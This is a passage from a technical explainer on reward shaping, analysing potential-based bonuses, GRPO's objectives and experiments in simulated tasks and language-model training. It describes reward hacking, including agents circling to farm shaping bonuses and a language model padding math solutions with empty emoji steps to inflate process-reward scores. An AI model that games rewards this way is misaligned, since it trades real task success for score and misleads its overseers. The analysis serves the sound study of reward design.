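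A potential can be seen as a first guess at the value of each state. The perfect guess is the optimal value function. On the track, the optimal values of the four squares are 97, 98, 99 and 100. If these are the potentials and the goal's potential is 0, every step towards the goal gives a reward of 0 and every step back gives −2. The best action then always has the highest immediate reward, so an agent doesn't need to look ahead. Nobody knows the optimal values before solving the task, so Ng, Harada and Russell suggested approximating them. In a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move makes about 0.8 squares of progress, they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential.

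A bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results for tasks where an agent must find a goal. If the starting values are too low, search time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, it grows only polynomially, because each action that falls short of its starting value makes the untried ones look better. A potential that is too pessimistic can thus leave the optimum unchanged but make it impractical to find.

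The equivalence is exact only when the estimates are stored in a table. With a neural network, changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. Bahrpeyma reports a 2025 finding by Müller and Kudenko that adding a constant to the potential changed how well shaping worked in deep reinforcement learning, although the constant makes no difference in the idealised theory.

Some learners gain even less from potential-based shaping. If a score-function method weights each action by the complete return that follows it, and the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the shaping terms cancel except for −Φ(s). This term is the same for every action in state s, so it acts as a baseline. It may reduce the noise, but it gives the search no direction on average if no episode reaches the goal. When GRPO scores whole answers to a prompt, shaping without discounting adds the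 same amount to each score, and subtracting the group average removes it. Potential-based shaping helps most when a learner updates its estimates before it knows how the episode ends.

A learner that stops exploring early can also end up with a different policy, even with a correct potential. Suppose the two exits worth 10 and 9 both have a potential of zero, and the corridor to the worse exit has a potential of 5. A table-based learner starts with all its values at zero and always takes the action that looks best. If it tries the worse corridor first, the bonus of 5 immediately raises its estimate for that direction, and it never tries the other one. Without shaping, both directions would still look equal after the first trip, and the learner might well try the better corridor next. The best policy under the shaped reward is still to take the exit worth 10, but the learner has to keep exploring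 to find it.

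## The objective that reinforcement learning of language models maximises

Popular reinforcement learning algorithms for language models rescale the rewards for each prompt before using them. As a result, the training objective may not be the average success rate, even when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no bonuses that might move the optimum. With these binary rewards, one can work out exactly which objective each rescaling produces.

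In this kind of training, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing its final number with a reference or running unit tests. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. The expected reward is the average of p over all prompts, which is usually the original objective.

### GRPO step by step

PPO, the older standard method, trains a second network to predict the expected reward for each prompt. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, explain that this network is expensive for language models, and that GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers instead. One update for one prompt works as follows:

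1. Sample a group of G answers from the current model and check each one.
2. Subtract the group's mean reward from each answer's reward.
3. Divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the answer's "advantage".
4. Change the parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of each answer, weighted by its advantage.

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43 = −0.58. The update makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

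Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with right-or-wrong rewards this update equals

σ × (average gradient of the right answers − average gradient of the wrong answers)

where σ is the group's standard deviation and each gradient is that of an answer's log-probability. Without the division in step 3, the factor would be σ² instead of σ. An evenly split group of 8 has a factor of 0.5 with the division and 0.25 without it. A group with one right answer has 0.33 with it and 0.11 without it. The division therefore gives lopsided groups a larger share of the total update.

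Practical versions of GRPO also limit how far an answer's probability can change in one round, and often add a KL penalty. The results below omit both and assume the answers come from the current model.

### Each update rule climbs its own function of p

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* as methods for maximising the same objective, the expected reward. Davis and Recht (2025) give a more precise account in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, proving that with right-or-wrong rewards, common algorithms maximise the average over prompts of h(p), where p is the model's probability of answering a prompt correctly and h is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm.

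For plain REINFORCE, the expected update is ∇p, so h(p) is just p.

Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and trains on the right ones as if a person had written them. Among the right answers, answer y appears with probability π(y)/p. The average of ∇log π(y), which is ∇π(y)/π(y), is therefore

Σ (π(y)/p) × (∇π(y)/π(y)) = ∇p/p = ∇ ln p

with the sum over right answers only. The function is the logarithm.

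In GRPO, subtracting the mean has almost no effect on the expected update when the group is large. The standard deviation is then close to √(p(1 − p)), so the expected update is

∇p/√(p(1 − p)) = ∇ (2 arcsin √p)

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, derive the same function for GRPO.

Davis and Recht also cover small groups. Suppose the weight on an answer depends only on whether it is right and on s, the number of right answers among the others in its group. If a right answer gets weight b_s and a wrong one gets a_s, the expected contribution for a given s is b_s ∇p + a_s ∇(1 − p) = (b_s − a_s)∇p. Averaging over s gives ∇p multiplied by a function of p. The integral of that function is h, which increases as long as right answers always get more weight than wrong ones.

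For small groups, h can differ noticeably from its large-group form. In GRPO with groups of two, every group that contains both a right and a wrong answer has a standard deviation of one half. Dividing by it doubles every update, so the objective is still the plain success rate. Many implementations also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A larger constant brings h closer to p.

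### When prompts compete

With a single prompt, every increasing h has the same optimum, because whatever raises p also raises h(p). If the model can answer every prompt correctly every time, doing so maximises the average of h(p), whichever h the algorithm uses. In both cases, which Davis and Recht point out, the choice of h affects only the path that training takes.

The optimum can differ when the model class forces a compromise between prompts. Suppose there are two prompts and the model class contains only two models:

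| | p on prompt 1 | p on prompt 2 | Average of p | Average of 2 arcsin √p | Average of ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 2.01 | −0.61 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.89 | −0.46 |

Model B answers more questions correctly, but GRPO's objective is higher for Model A. Moving from Model B to Model A raises the success rate p on prompt 1 from 0.80 to 0.98, which adds 0.64 to 2 arcsin √p, and lowers it on prompt 2 from 0.50 to 0.30, which subtracts only 0.41. The average of log p, like the plain average of p, is higher for Model B.

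The figures for GRPO assume large groups. Under Davis and Recht's exact formula, Model B is still better with groups of 4, while Model A is slightly better with groups of 8. Changing the group size to reduce noise or save memory may therefore also change which model is optimal.

Davis and Recht compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between hinge and logistic loss. Minimising either loss can separate two classes perfectly when a linear rule can do so, and the two losses give similar classifiers with enough data, but neither is best for every task. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other h to the identity, and expect the best choice to depend on the context. Although hinge and logistic loss are both calibrated, they can select different classifiers when the model class is limited.

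### Dr. GRPO and the two divisions

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already objected to dividing by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), omits this division, which makes the objective the average success rate again. Gong and colleagues note that the group mean still includes the answer being scored, which multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G. This factor is the same for every prompt, so it does not change the optimum.

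Bay and Yearick estimated the reweighting on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With very large groups, problems that the model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would receive 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of 8, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%. The gap is smaller with groups of 8 because the answers in a group for a very easy or very hard problem are often all correct or all wrong, and such groups contribute nothing to the update.

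After 150 steps of that simulation, the average success rate on the quarter of prompts that started hardest was 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. But each of the 6,000 simulated prompts had its own parameter, so no prompt could improve at another's expense. Both objectives had the same optimum, and GRPO got closer to it within the 150 steps. At equal learning rates, GRPO's updates are also at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's, since σ is never above one half.

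Dr. GRPO also removes a second division. The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens, the words or word pieces the model generates. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token carries a penalty of 0.0058 when the answer is 100 tokens long and 0.00058 when it is 1,000 tokens long. A model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer. Among right answers, the division favours short ones.

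Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, without hurting performance on the test problems. Because they removed both divisions together, the experiment does not separate their effects, although the division by length is the more obvious cause of long wrong answers.

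They also found the length division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula does not include it. Those programs were therefore maximising a different objective from the published one.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) separately tested the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Omitting the division raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's scores for expressing its uncertainty faithfully by 0.06 on average. The division can also magnify a small added reward until training collapses.

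### One success in k tries

Sometimes only one success is needed. A programmer with good unit tests can sample k programs and keep any that passes. The original objective is then pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p, where p is the probability that a single sample is correct, so an algorithm can maximise pass@k by reweighting ordinary updates. Thrampoulidis and colleagues construct an unbiased estimate of this gradient. They also show that an earlier method, which adjusts GRPO's advantages to improve pass@k, in effect maximises (2/k) arcsin √(pass@k) when groups are large.

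The objectives differ in how much they value a small increase in p:

| Objective | Weight at p = 0.05 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large groups | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Average of ln p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| pass@8 | 5.6 | 0.06 | almost 0 |

Pass@8 barely rises when a model improves on prompts it already solves half the time. This is sensible if users will sample eight answers and can recognise a right one, but not if they will see only one. Suppose one model has success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on two prompts, and another has 0.4 on both. Pass@8 averages 0.78 for the first model and 0.98 for the second, although a single answer is right 50% of the time with the first and 40% with the second.

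The logarithm combines pass@k for every k. Its series is

ln p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

and (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability of failing k times in a row. Up to a constant, the first N terms therefore equal pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@N/N. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, prove that averaging the gradients of the right answers among N samples, and skipping the prompt if there are none, climbs exactly this shortened sum. More samples make the REINFORCE gradient less noisy, but here they also bring the objective closer to ln p.

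Tajwar and colleagues regard ln p as the more principled objective and expected reward as a workaround for the missing derivative. They compared their method, MaxRL, with cross-entropy training on ImageNet classification, where cross-entropy can maximise ln p directly. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely matched cross-entropy, while REINFORCE made little progress from a low initial success rate.

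They then trained Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics. On four sets of test problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single answers. It also needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to reach the same pass@k, assuming a perfect checker to pick out the right answer. The larger weight that ln p puts on hard prompts may simply help the search, so these gains do not show that ln p has a better optimum for single answers.

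### Sharpening the answer distribution

Training can raise single-answer accuracy by concentrating probability on answers that the model already favours, an effect that researchers call sharpening. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, traces it to the success rate itself. Let q(a) be the probability that the model gives final answer a, so that p is the value of q for the right answer. Then

p = ½ (2p − Σ q(a)²) + ½ Σ q(a)²

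The part in brackets is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of probability forecasts. Its expected value is highest when the forecast matches the true proportions. The last term is half the probability that two sampled answers agree, and it rises when probability concentrates on any one answer, even if that answer is wrong.

The two parts conflict when a model cannot tell some prompts apart. Suppose the right answer is A for 70% of such prompts and B for the other 30%. Always answering A gives the best average success rate, 70%. A model that randomly answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time would be right only 58% of the time. But with 16 tries per prompt, this second model would find the right answer on 99.9% of prompts, while the model that always answers A would stay at 70%.

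GRPO's objective also favours always answering A. Fan compares other objectives on a case where three answers are right for 62.5%, 25% and 12.5% of the prompts:

| Objective | Optimal probabilities of the three answers |
|---|---|
| Average of p | 1, 0, 0 |
| GRPO, large groups | 1, 0, 0 |
| MaxRL, groups of 8 | 0.73, 0.26, 0.01 |
| pass@4 | 0.51, 0.33, 0.16 |
| Average of ln p | 0.625, 0.25, 0.125 |

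Among objectives that depend only on p, only the logarithm has an optimum that always matches the true proportions. Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation would not stop the sharpening, because the plain success rate has the same optimum in this example. Tajwar and colleagues also saw pass@k fall sharply in a long training run on grade-school mathematics that used a version of REINFORCE without that division.

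Fan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO for 150 steps. On 500 competition problems, single-answer accuracy rose from 38.8% to 51.4% under ordinary sampling. At a lower temperature, which already concentrates the answers, it rose only from 51.5% to 55.7%. Pass@16 stayed at 83.6% on these problems and fell from 56.7% to 53.7% on a harder set. Much of the gain therefore came from concentrating the model's output distribution, although the run was short and the model was small.

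If users see only one answer, always giving the most common one is optimal for prompts that the model will never learn to distinguish. But a model that could have learned to distinguish them later may never do so, because once it stops producing a less common answer, it gets no reward that could teach it when that answer is right. Fan simulated this with features that the model learned ten times more slowly than its general preference for common answers. After GRPO, the model's most likely answer was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 82.1% after training on the Brier score. Fan has not yet tested the Brier-based method on a large language model.

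## Experiments with shaped rewards in simulated tasks

The invariance theorem shows which bonuses are safe in every task, but not how much faster an agent learns with a safe bonus or how often an unsafe one does harm. Simulated tasks are good for measuring both because researchers can run any policy many times and score it on any reward.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to stay upright and then ride to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next. The goal was 1,000 metres from the start, according to Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues (2026), in *Path following and stabilization of a bicycle model*. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty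 for riding away. Randløv and Alstrøm report that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, although *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes it as circling the goal.

Circling can earn more than reaching the goal if the agent gets one point for each metre it moves closer and loses none for moving away. One lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius takes it about 60 metres closer and then 60 metres further away, so it earns about 60 points and ends up where it began. Riding 1,000 metres straight to the goal earns 1,000 points, and the circling agent passes that total on its 17th lap. Subtracting a point for each metre the agent moves away fixes this, because every closed loop then earns zero. This is potential-based shaping without discounting, with minus the distance to the goal as the potential.

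The bicycle's circles alone do not show that the reward moved the optimum, though later papers often cite the bicycle as an example of this. In the simplified version above, a straight ride earns one point per metre, while a 188-metre lap earns only about a third of a point per metre. An agent that discounts future rewards heavily enough would earn more by riding straight, even under the flawed reward. If such an agent circled anyway, it had failed to find the better policy. The real agent stayed so close to the start that it may never have reached the goal.

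### Two policies under two rewards

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a trained policy's behaviour does not show whether the reward was wrong or the learner failed to maximise it.

One can often find out by scoring the learned policy and a reference policy under both the original and the training reward. The reference can be any policy that does well on the original objective, such as a hand-written one. On the four-square track from the discussion of potentials, the obvious reference walks straight to the goal. If a trained agent instead shuttles back and forth for 1,000 steps, the scores are:

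| Policy | Original reward | With 3 extra for each step right | With the change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Back and forth for 1,000 steps | −1,000 | 500 | −1,000 |

Under the plain bonus, the shuttling agent scores higher than the reference on the training reward but lower on the original one. The reference is optimal for the original objective, so the bonus has changed the optimum, and longer training will not correct this. Under the potential-based reward, shuttling scores lower than the reference on both rewards, so an agent that still does it has not learned the task.

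The test is less conclusive if the reference is good but not optimal, because a third policy might still be best under both rewards. If the learned policy scores lower than the reference under both, the learner failed to maximize its reward, but the optimum may have moved as well. The scores also need to use the learner's discount factor and episode length, since either can change which policy scores higher.

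### Grid worlds

The experiments in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* used only potential-based bonuses, which cannot change the optimal policy, so they measured the speed of learning. The agent starts in one corner of a square grid, with the goal in the opposite corner. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. Every step gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting.

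Ng, Harada and Russell compared three versions of the reward: no shaping, a potential equal to minus the estimated number of steps to the goal, and half that potential. The rewards for single steps are:

| | No shaping | Half potential | Full potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square closer to the goal | −1 | −0.375 | 0.25 |
| One square further away | −1 | −1.625 | −2.25 |
| Average when heading for the goal | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

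Without shaping, every step gets the same penalty, whether or not it is in the right direction, so the agent can distinguish good steps from bad ones only by how long the rest of the trip takes. The agent learned faster with either potential than with none, and fastest with the full one. The full potential was only a rough estimate based on distance, and the halved one was wrong by a factor of two, so a potential doesn't have to be accurate to help.

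In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

−((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t

where n is the number of flags collected and t is the estimated number of steps to the goal. If t is 30, the potential starts at −27 and rises by 6 with each flag. The subtracted 0.5 assumes that the agent is, on average, halfway to its next target. This potential also sped up learning, and a more finely tuned estimate helped more.

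The bad advice that Behboudian and colleagues tested on a 2-by-2 grid moved the optimum. An agent that counts the expert's rewards earns more by stepping away from the goal and back forever than by entering it, but this loop earns nothing on the original reward. Too little exploration was probably not the problem, because raising the initial share of random moves from 10% to 30% or 50% did not help the learned-potential method of 2015 find the best policy.

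Behboudian and colleagues' own method, which leaves the reward unchanged and fades the advice out, gained little from good advice on the small grid, where plain Sarsa needs only a few episodes. The gains were clearer on a 20-by-20 grid, with advice lasting 100 episodes, and on cart-pole, with advice lasting 200. They also tuned the learning rates separately for each method, so the comparison shows how well the methods can work after tuning, which is usually better than on a first attempt.

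### A running humanoid

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested shaping on a much larger problem, teaching a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds. A neural network controlled ten leg joints, and PPO trained it on 4,096 simulated copies of the robot for 1,000 rounds. The baseline reward combined positive terms for matching the commanded speed and turning rate with penalties for jerky movements, high torques and falling over.

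Jeon and colleagues then added three reward terms, for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. In the direct version, the robot earned these rewards at every step for its current posture. In the potential-based version, it earned only the change in them from one step to the next. They trained each version ten times and compared the two versions on the baseline reward alone.

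All three versions reached similar performance within the 1,000 rounds. The runs with potential-based rewards, the safe form, got there only slightly sooner and with a slightly higher baseline reward. They differed more clearly in consistency, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for the baseline alone.

Jeon and colleagues also varied the weight of each added term from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. The potential-based results changed little. With heavily weighted direct rewards, the robot met the posture targets but scored lower on the baseline reward. The upright term lowered that score the most, because a running body naturally leans and sways. A moved optimum would be expected to produce this pattern, although completing the test would require scoring the potential-trained runners under the direct reward. The robots'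 average running height also fits this explanation, at 0.596 metres with direct rewards, close to the 0.6-metre target, and 0.639 metres with potential-based ones.

However, Jeon and colleagues departed slightly from the form of potential-based shaping that preserves the optimal policy. Discounting the potential made training unstable, so they left the discount out of the bonus while PPO kept its own discount factor of 0.99. By the earlier formula for this mismatch, this leaves a direct reward with one hundredth (1 − 0.99) of the weight. Even multiplying the weight by ten gives only a tenth of a direct reward at the original weight. This probably explains much of why the potential-based terms were so insensitive to scaling, but a large enough weight would still distort the gait.

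Without the posture terms, the baseline robots ran with their legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns. Their learning had got stuck on a gait that was not the optimum of the baseline reward, since the potential-trained robots ran with straighter legs and earned more of that reward. Jeon and colleagues suggest that turning the legs inwards helped the robots avoid falling early in training, and that the habit persisted after it stopped being useful.

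### Potentials from vision-language and language models

Writing a potential by hand requires knowing how close each state is to success. Müller and Kudenko had a vision-language model choose which of two images looked closer to the goal, then trained a smaller network to learn a score from these choices. They compared using such a score as a potential with adding it directly to the original reward. The direct version adapts RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score as the whole reward.

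The tasks used a simulated robot arm at a table or in a kitchen. Each method had five training runs, all using SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. The original reward was 1 for each step in which the object was in its goal position and 0 otherwise. With this reward alone, runs that happened to reach the goal soon learned the task, but many others received no reward throughout training. The training objective was the same as the original objective, so a shifted optimum can't explain these failures.

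Five of the tasks, with the accuracy of the model's choices, were:

| Task | Correct choices | Score added directly | Score used as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a window | 54.7% | Better than no shaping | Better than no shaping |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Interfered with learning a good policy | Better than no shaping |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Interfered with learning a good policy | Better than no shaping |
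| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Interfered with learning a good policy | Better than no shaping |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Better than no shaping | Better than no shaping |

Always choosing the same position would be right 49.5% of the time. The model did little better than that with the window, yet direct rewards helped there and did harm with the burner, where the model was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy therefore did not determine whether the direct reward was safe. Which states the model gets wrong may matter more, since one state with a mistakenly high score can be enough to attract the agent.

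Müller and Kudenko attribute the poor policies to false incentives in the direct reward. This is plausible, but they report only returns on the original reward. Confirming it would also require checking that the poor policies scored higher than a successful one on the learned reward.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with an artificial judge of known accuracy and trained 20 agents to open a door at each accuracy level. When the judge was always wrong, its potentials slowed early learning, but the agents still learned the task and eventually did better than agents without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misdirected bonuses may have made the agents explore more. The judge's information clearly sped up learning once its accuracy reached 60%.

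In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose using a language model's progress scores as the potential. They checked the optimum without any training by listing all four fixed policies in a three-state problem. Moving forward twice reaches the end and earns a reward of 1 on the second step, while staying earns a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the start. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the end has a discounted return of 0.9. It remained the best policy under all four potentials they tried, including one up to 20 times as large as the reward.

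However, their check did not set the potential of the end state to zero. With a constant potential of 1, they report a shaped value of 0.71, whereas a potential of zero at the end would give −0.1. This did not change the best policy with the potentials they chose, but it could with others. If the end state has a potential of −3 and the other two states have zero, finishing is worth 0.9 − 0.81 × 3 = −1.53. Repeatedly moving forward and returning to the start is worth −0.47, which is higher, so the best policy under the shaped reward never finishes.

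Hounwanou and colleagues also trained agents to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in MiniGrid, a family of small grid puzzles. The success rate was 28.1% for plain PPO and 9.3% for an agent with a language-model planner. They had switched shaping off to save computation, so the lower rate is not evidence against it. The planner's wording never matched the phrases the program used to recognise completed steps, so the agent spent every episode on the first step of its plan.

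### Rewards written by a language model

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, let a language model write the shaped reward itself, as a short program, with no requirement that it come from a potential. In most runs the model was Claude Haiku 4.5. PPO then trained agents on MiniGrid puzzles for 3,000 episodes, with ten random seeds per condition. In one condition, the model could revise its program up to three times after short trial runs, with the results and a list of common mistakes to guide it. The success rates over the last 100 episodes included:

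| Puzzle | No shaping | First program | Revised program | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal on an 8-by-8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Crossing a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Finding a goal among four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Ball, key, door and box | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

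Unsafe bonuses helped a lot on the first two puzzles, where the agent hardly ever received the original reward without them. Rewarding intermediate steps made the original reward reachable. On the last puzzle, every method failed, including plain training on the original reward, so the task was too hard for the search.

One program for the 8-by-8 grid gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting this bonus and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues do not report what a successful agent would have earned from the same program, but it can be estimated. If solving the puzzle takes 30 steps, 20 of them forward, and gives 1 point at the end, it is worth about 1.1 points with the discount factor of 0.99 used in these runs. Walking endlessly around a room, with three steps forward for every turn, is worth about 1.5 points, so the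 bonus had probably moved the optimum.

The lower success rates on the lava and four-room puzzles are harder to interpret. Success rates alone don't show whether the bonuses made another policy optimal or only slowed learning within the 3,000 episodes.

Wang and colleagues used an automatic warning for this kind of problem, which triggers when the average shaped return is above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of episodes succeed. They call it a heuristic rather than proof of reward hacking. A sound reward program can also trigger it. If the program gives 0.3 for the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal, an agent that has learned only the first two steps gets 0.6 with no successes, even though finishing would get it 1.6. The warning doesn't take into account the score a successful policy would get under the same program. In reruns with three seeds, removing the warning raised success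 on the corridor puzzle from 71% to 100%. Removing a different warning had the same effect, so much of the improvement may be due to chance.

Repeating the training can also help locate the problem. On the 8-by-8 grid, success varied with a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between programs and 0.3 points between training runs, so a bad result was much more likely to come from the program than from an unlucky run. Some programs handled the puzzle's interface incorrectly, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions. Such errors no longer appeared in the code checks when Wang and colleagues gave the model a complete description of the interface.

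It is less clear how much the revisions themselves contributed. Wang and colleagues compared revision with a first attempt that received the same description and list of mistakes, using three language models and two puzzles. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The size of a bonus can matter as much as its form. Wang and colleagues also tested a curiosity bonus on a 5-by-5 version of the key-and-door puzzle, which agents solved 99.8% of the time without any bonus. Success fell to 13.2% when the bonus had a weight of 0.1, but was 100% when the weight was 0.01.

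Training time can have a similarly large effect even when the reward stays the same. A simulated one-legged robot trained with its ordinary reward earned an average return of 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600. Someone who stopped at 1,000 episodes might have blamed the reward when the robot was only learning slowly.

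## Experiments with added rewards in language-model training

Unlike an agent in a grid world, which has a fixed set of moves, a language model writes its own steps and can write any number of them. A reward for each good step therefore gives it many more ways to score without solving the problem. Some popular training methods also rescale rewards, which can make a tiny bonus as influential as the reward for solving the problem. Controlled experiments have produced both kinds of failure.

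### Rewards for single steps

A model may write twenty lines of mathematics before its answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, a mistake in line 15 makes the whole attempt less likely in future, including the 14 correct lines before it. A process reward model gives more precise feedback. This learned model takes the problem and the solution so far, and scores the latest step between 0 and 1 to estimate whether it is correct. An outcome reward model instead estimates whether the final answer is correct.

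Researchers had already used process reward models to pick the best of several finished solutions and to guide a search through partial ones. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these models' scores also work as training rewards. To get training labels without human annotators, they had a language model continue each partial solution eight times and counted the latest step as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. This rule tests whether the problem is still solvable from that point, so a step that adds nothing will usually pass if the step before it passed.

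They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO. A correct final answer earned 5 points, each step earned its score, and a KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. The accuracies on the MATH test, a set of competition problems, were:

| Training reward | Always choosing the most likely next token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correctness only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
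| Correctness and outcome model | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Correctness and step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Correctness and normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Correctness and normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36% | 12.84% |

The outcome model made no difference, probably because training already included an exact check of the answer. The step scores made the language model much worse than it was before training, and normalising them only delayed the decline.

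One of the trained model's solutions shows how it could earn a high reward by adding empty steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote five very short steps, which scored between 0.93 and 0.98 each, and then a long series of steps that each contained a single word or an emoji. These empty steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but there were so many that the solution earned 146 points. The five opening steps and a correct answer would have earned less than 10.

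Padded solutions therefore earned more training reward than concise correct ones, while accuracy fell by more than half, so the optimum had moved. A padded solution that also ended with the right answer would have earned even more, so wrong answers were not optimal. But at that length a correct answer adds only about 3% to the return, which is a weak training signal for correctness.

### Two repairs, and whether they keep the optimum

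Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to stop the padding. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

min(score − η, 0)

With a threshold of η = 0.9, Clip gives a step that scores 0.95 a reward of 0 and an empty step that scores 0.15 a reward of −0.75, so extra steps can never raise the return. Clip can still penalise a correct solution if the process reward model gives its steps low scores because they are unusual. If correctness is worth 5 points, a correct solution would need at least six low-scoring steps before a wrong one could get a higher return.

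Their other method, Delta, pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets only the reward for correctness. For a solution with five steps and scores s₁ to s₅, the added rewards are

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + (s₃ − s₄) + s₄ = s₁

The total can't exceed 1, however many steps the model writes.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping, with minus the score as the potential. But potential-based shaping would also include the change in potential from the bare problem to the first step, which would cancel the first step's score, s₁, and leave the same constant for every solution. Without that term, the total bonus depends on how a solution begins. Suppose a conventional opening scores 0.95 and leads to the right answer 60% of the time, while an unusual one scores 0.45 and leads to it 68% of the time. With a correct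 answer worth 5, the expected returns are 0.95 + 3.0 = 3.95 and 0.45 + 3.4 = 3.85, so the less accurate opening has the higher expected return. Because first-step scores differ by at most 1, this shift can lower accuracy by at most 20 percentage points on any problem.

The timing of the rewards also differs from potential-based shaping, because each step's reward depends on the next step, which the model has not written yet. PPO evaluates a step by the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, which Gao and colleagues prove equals the step's own score plus the reward for correctness. The term that would cancel the step's score is in the previous step's reward, which PPO leaves out of this sum. Each step therefore still gets credit for its own score, even though only the first step's score remains in the total reward.

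This leaves a weak incentive to add unnecessary steps. Once the model could finish, a correct last step earns 5 points, or 5.95 if the model first inserts another step that scores 0.95. But under Delta this advantage never exceeds 1 point at any decision and does not accumulate as it did with the plain step scores.

Both repairs prevented a loss of about 19 points in accuracy, but the step scores added very little. When the model chose the most likely token each time, its accuracy on MATH was 30.58% with the correctness reward alone, 30.30% with Clip, 30.68% with Delta and 31.44% with both, a gain of 43 problems out of 5,000. On five other models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, adding the combined version to the correctness reward changed this accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.68 points. When tokens were sampled instead, accuracy rose on all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

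### A tiny bonus that took over training

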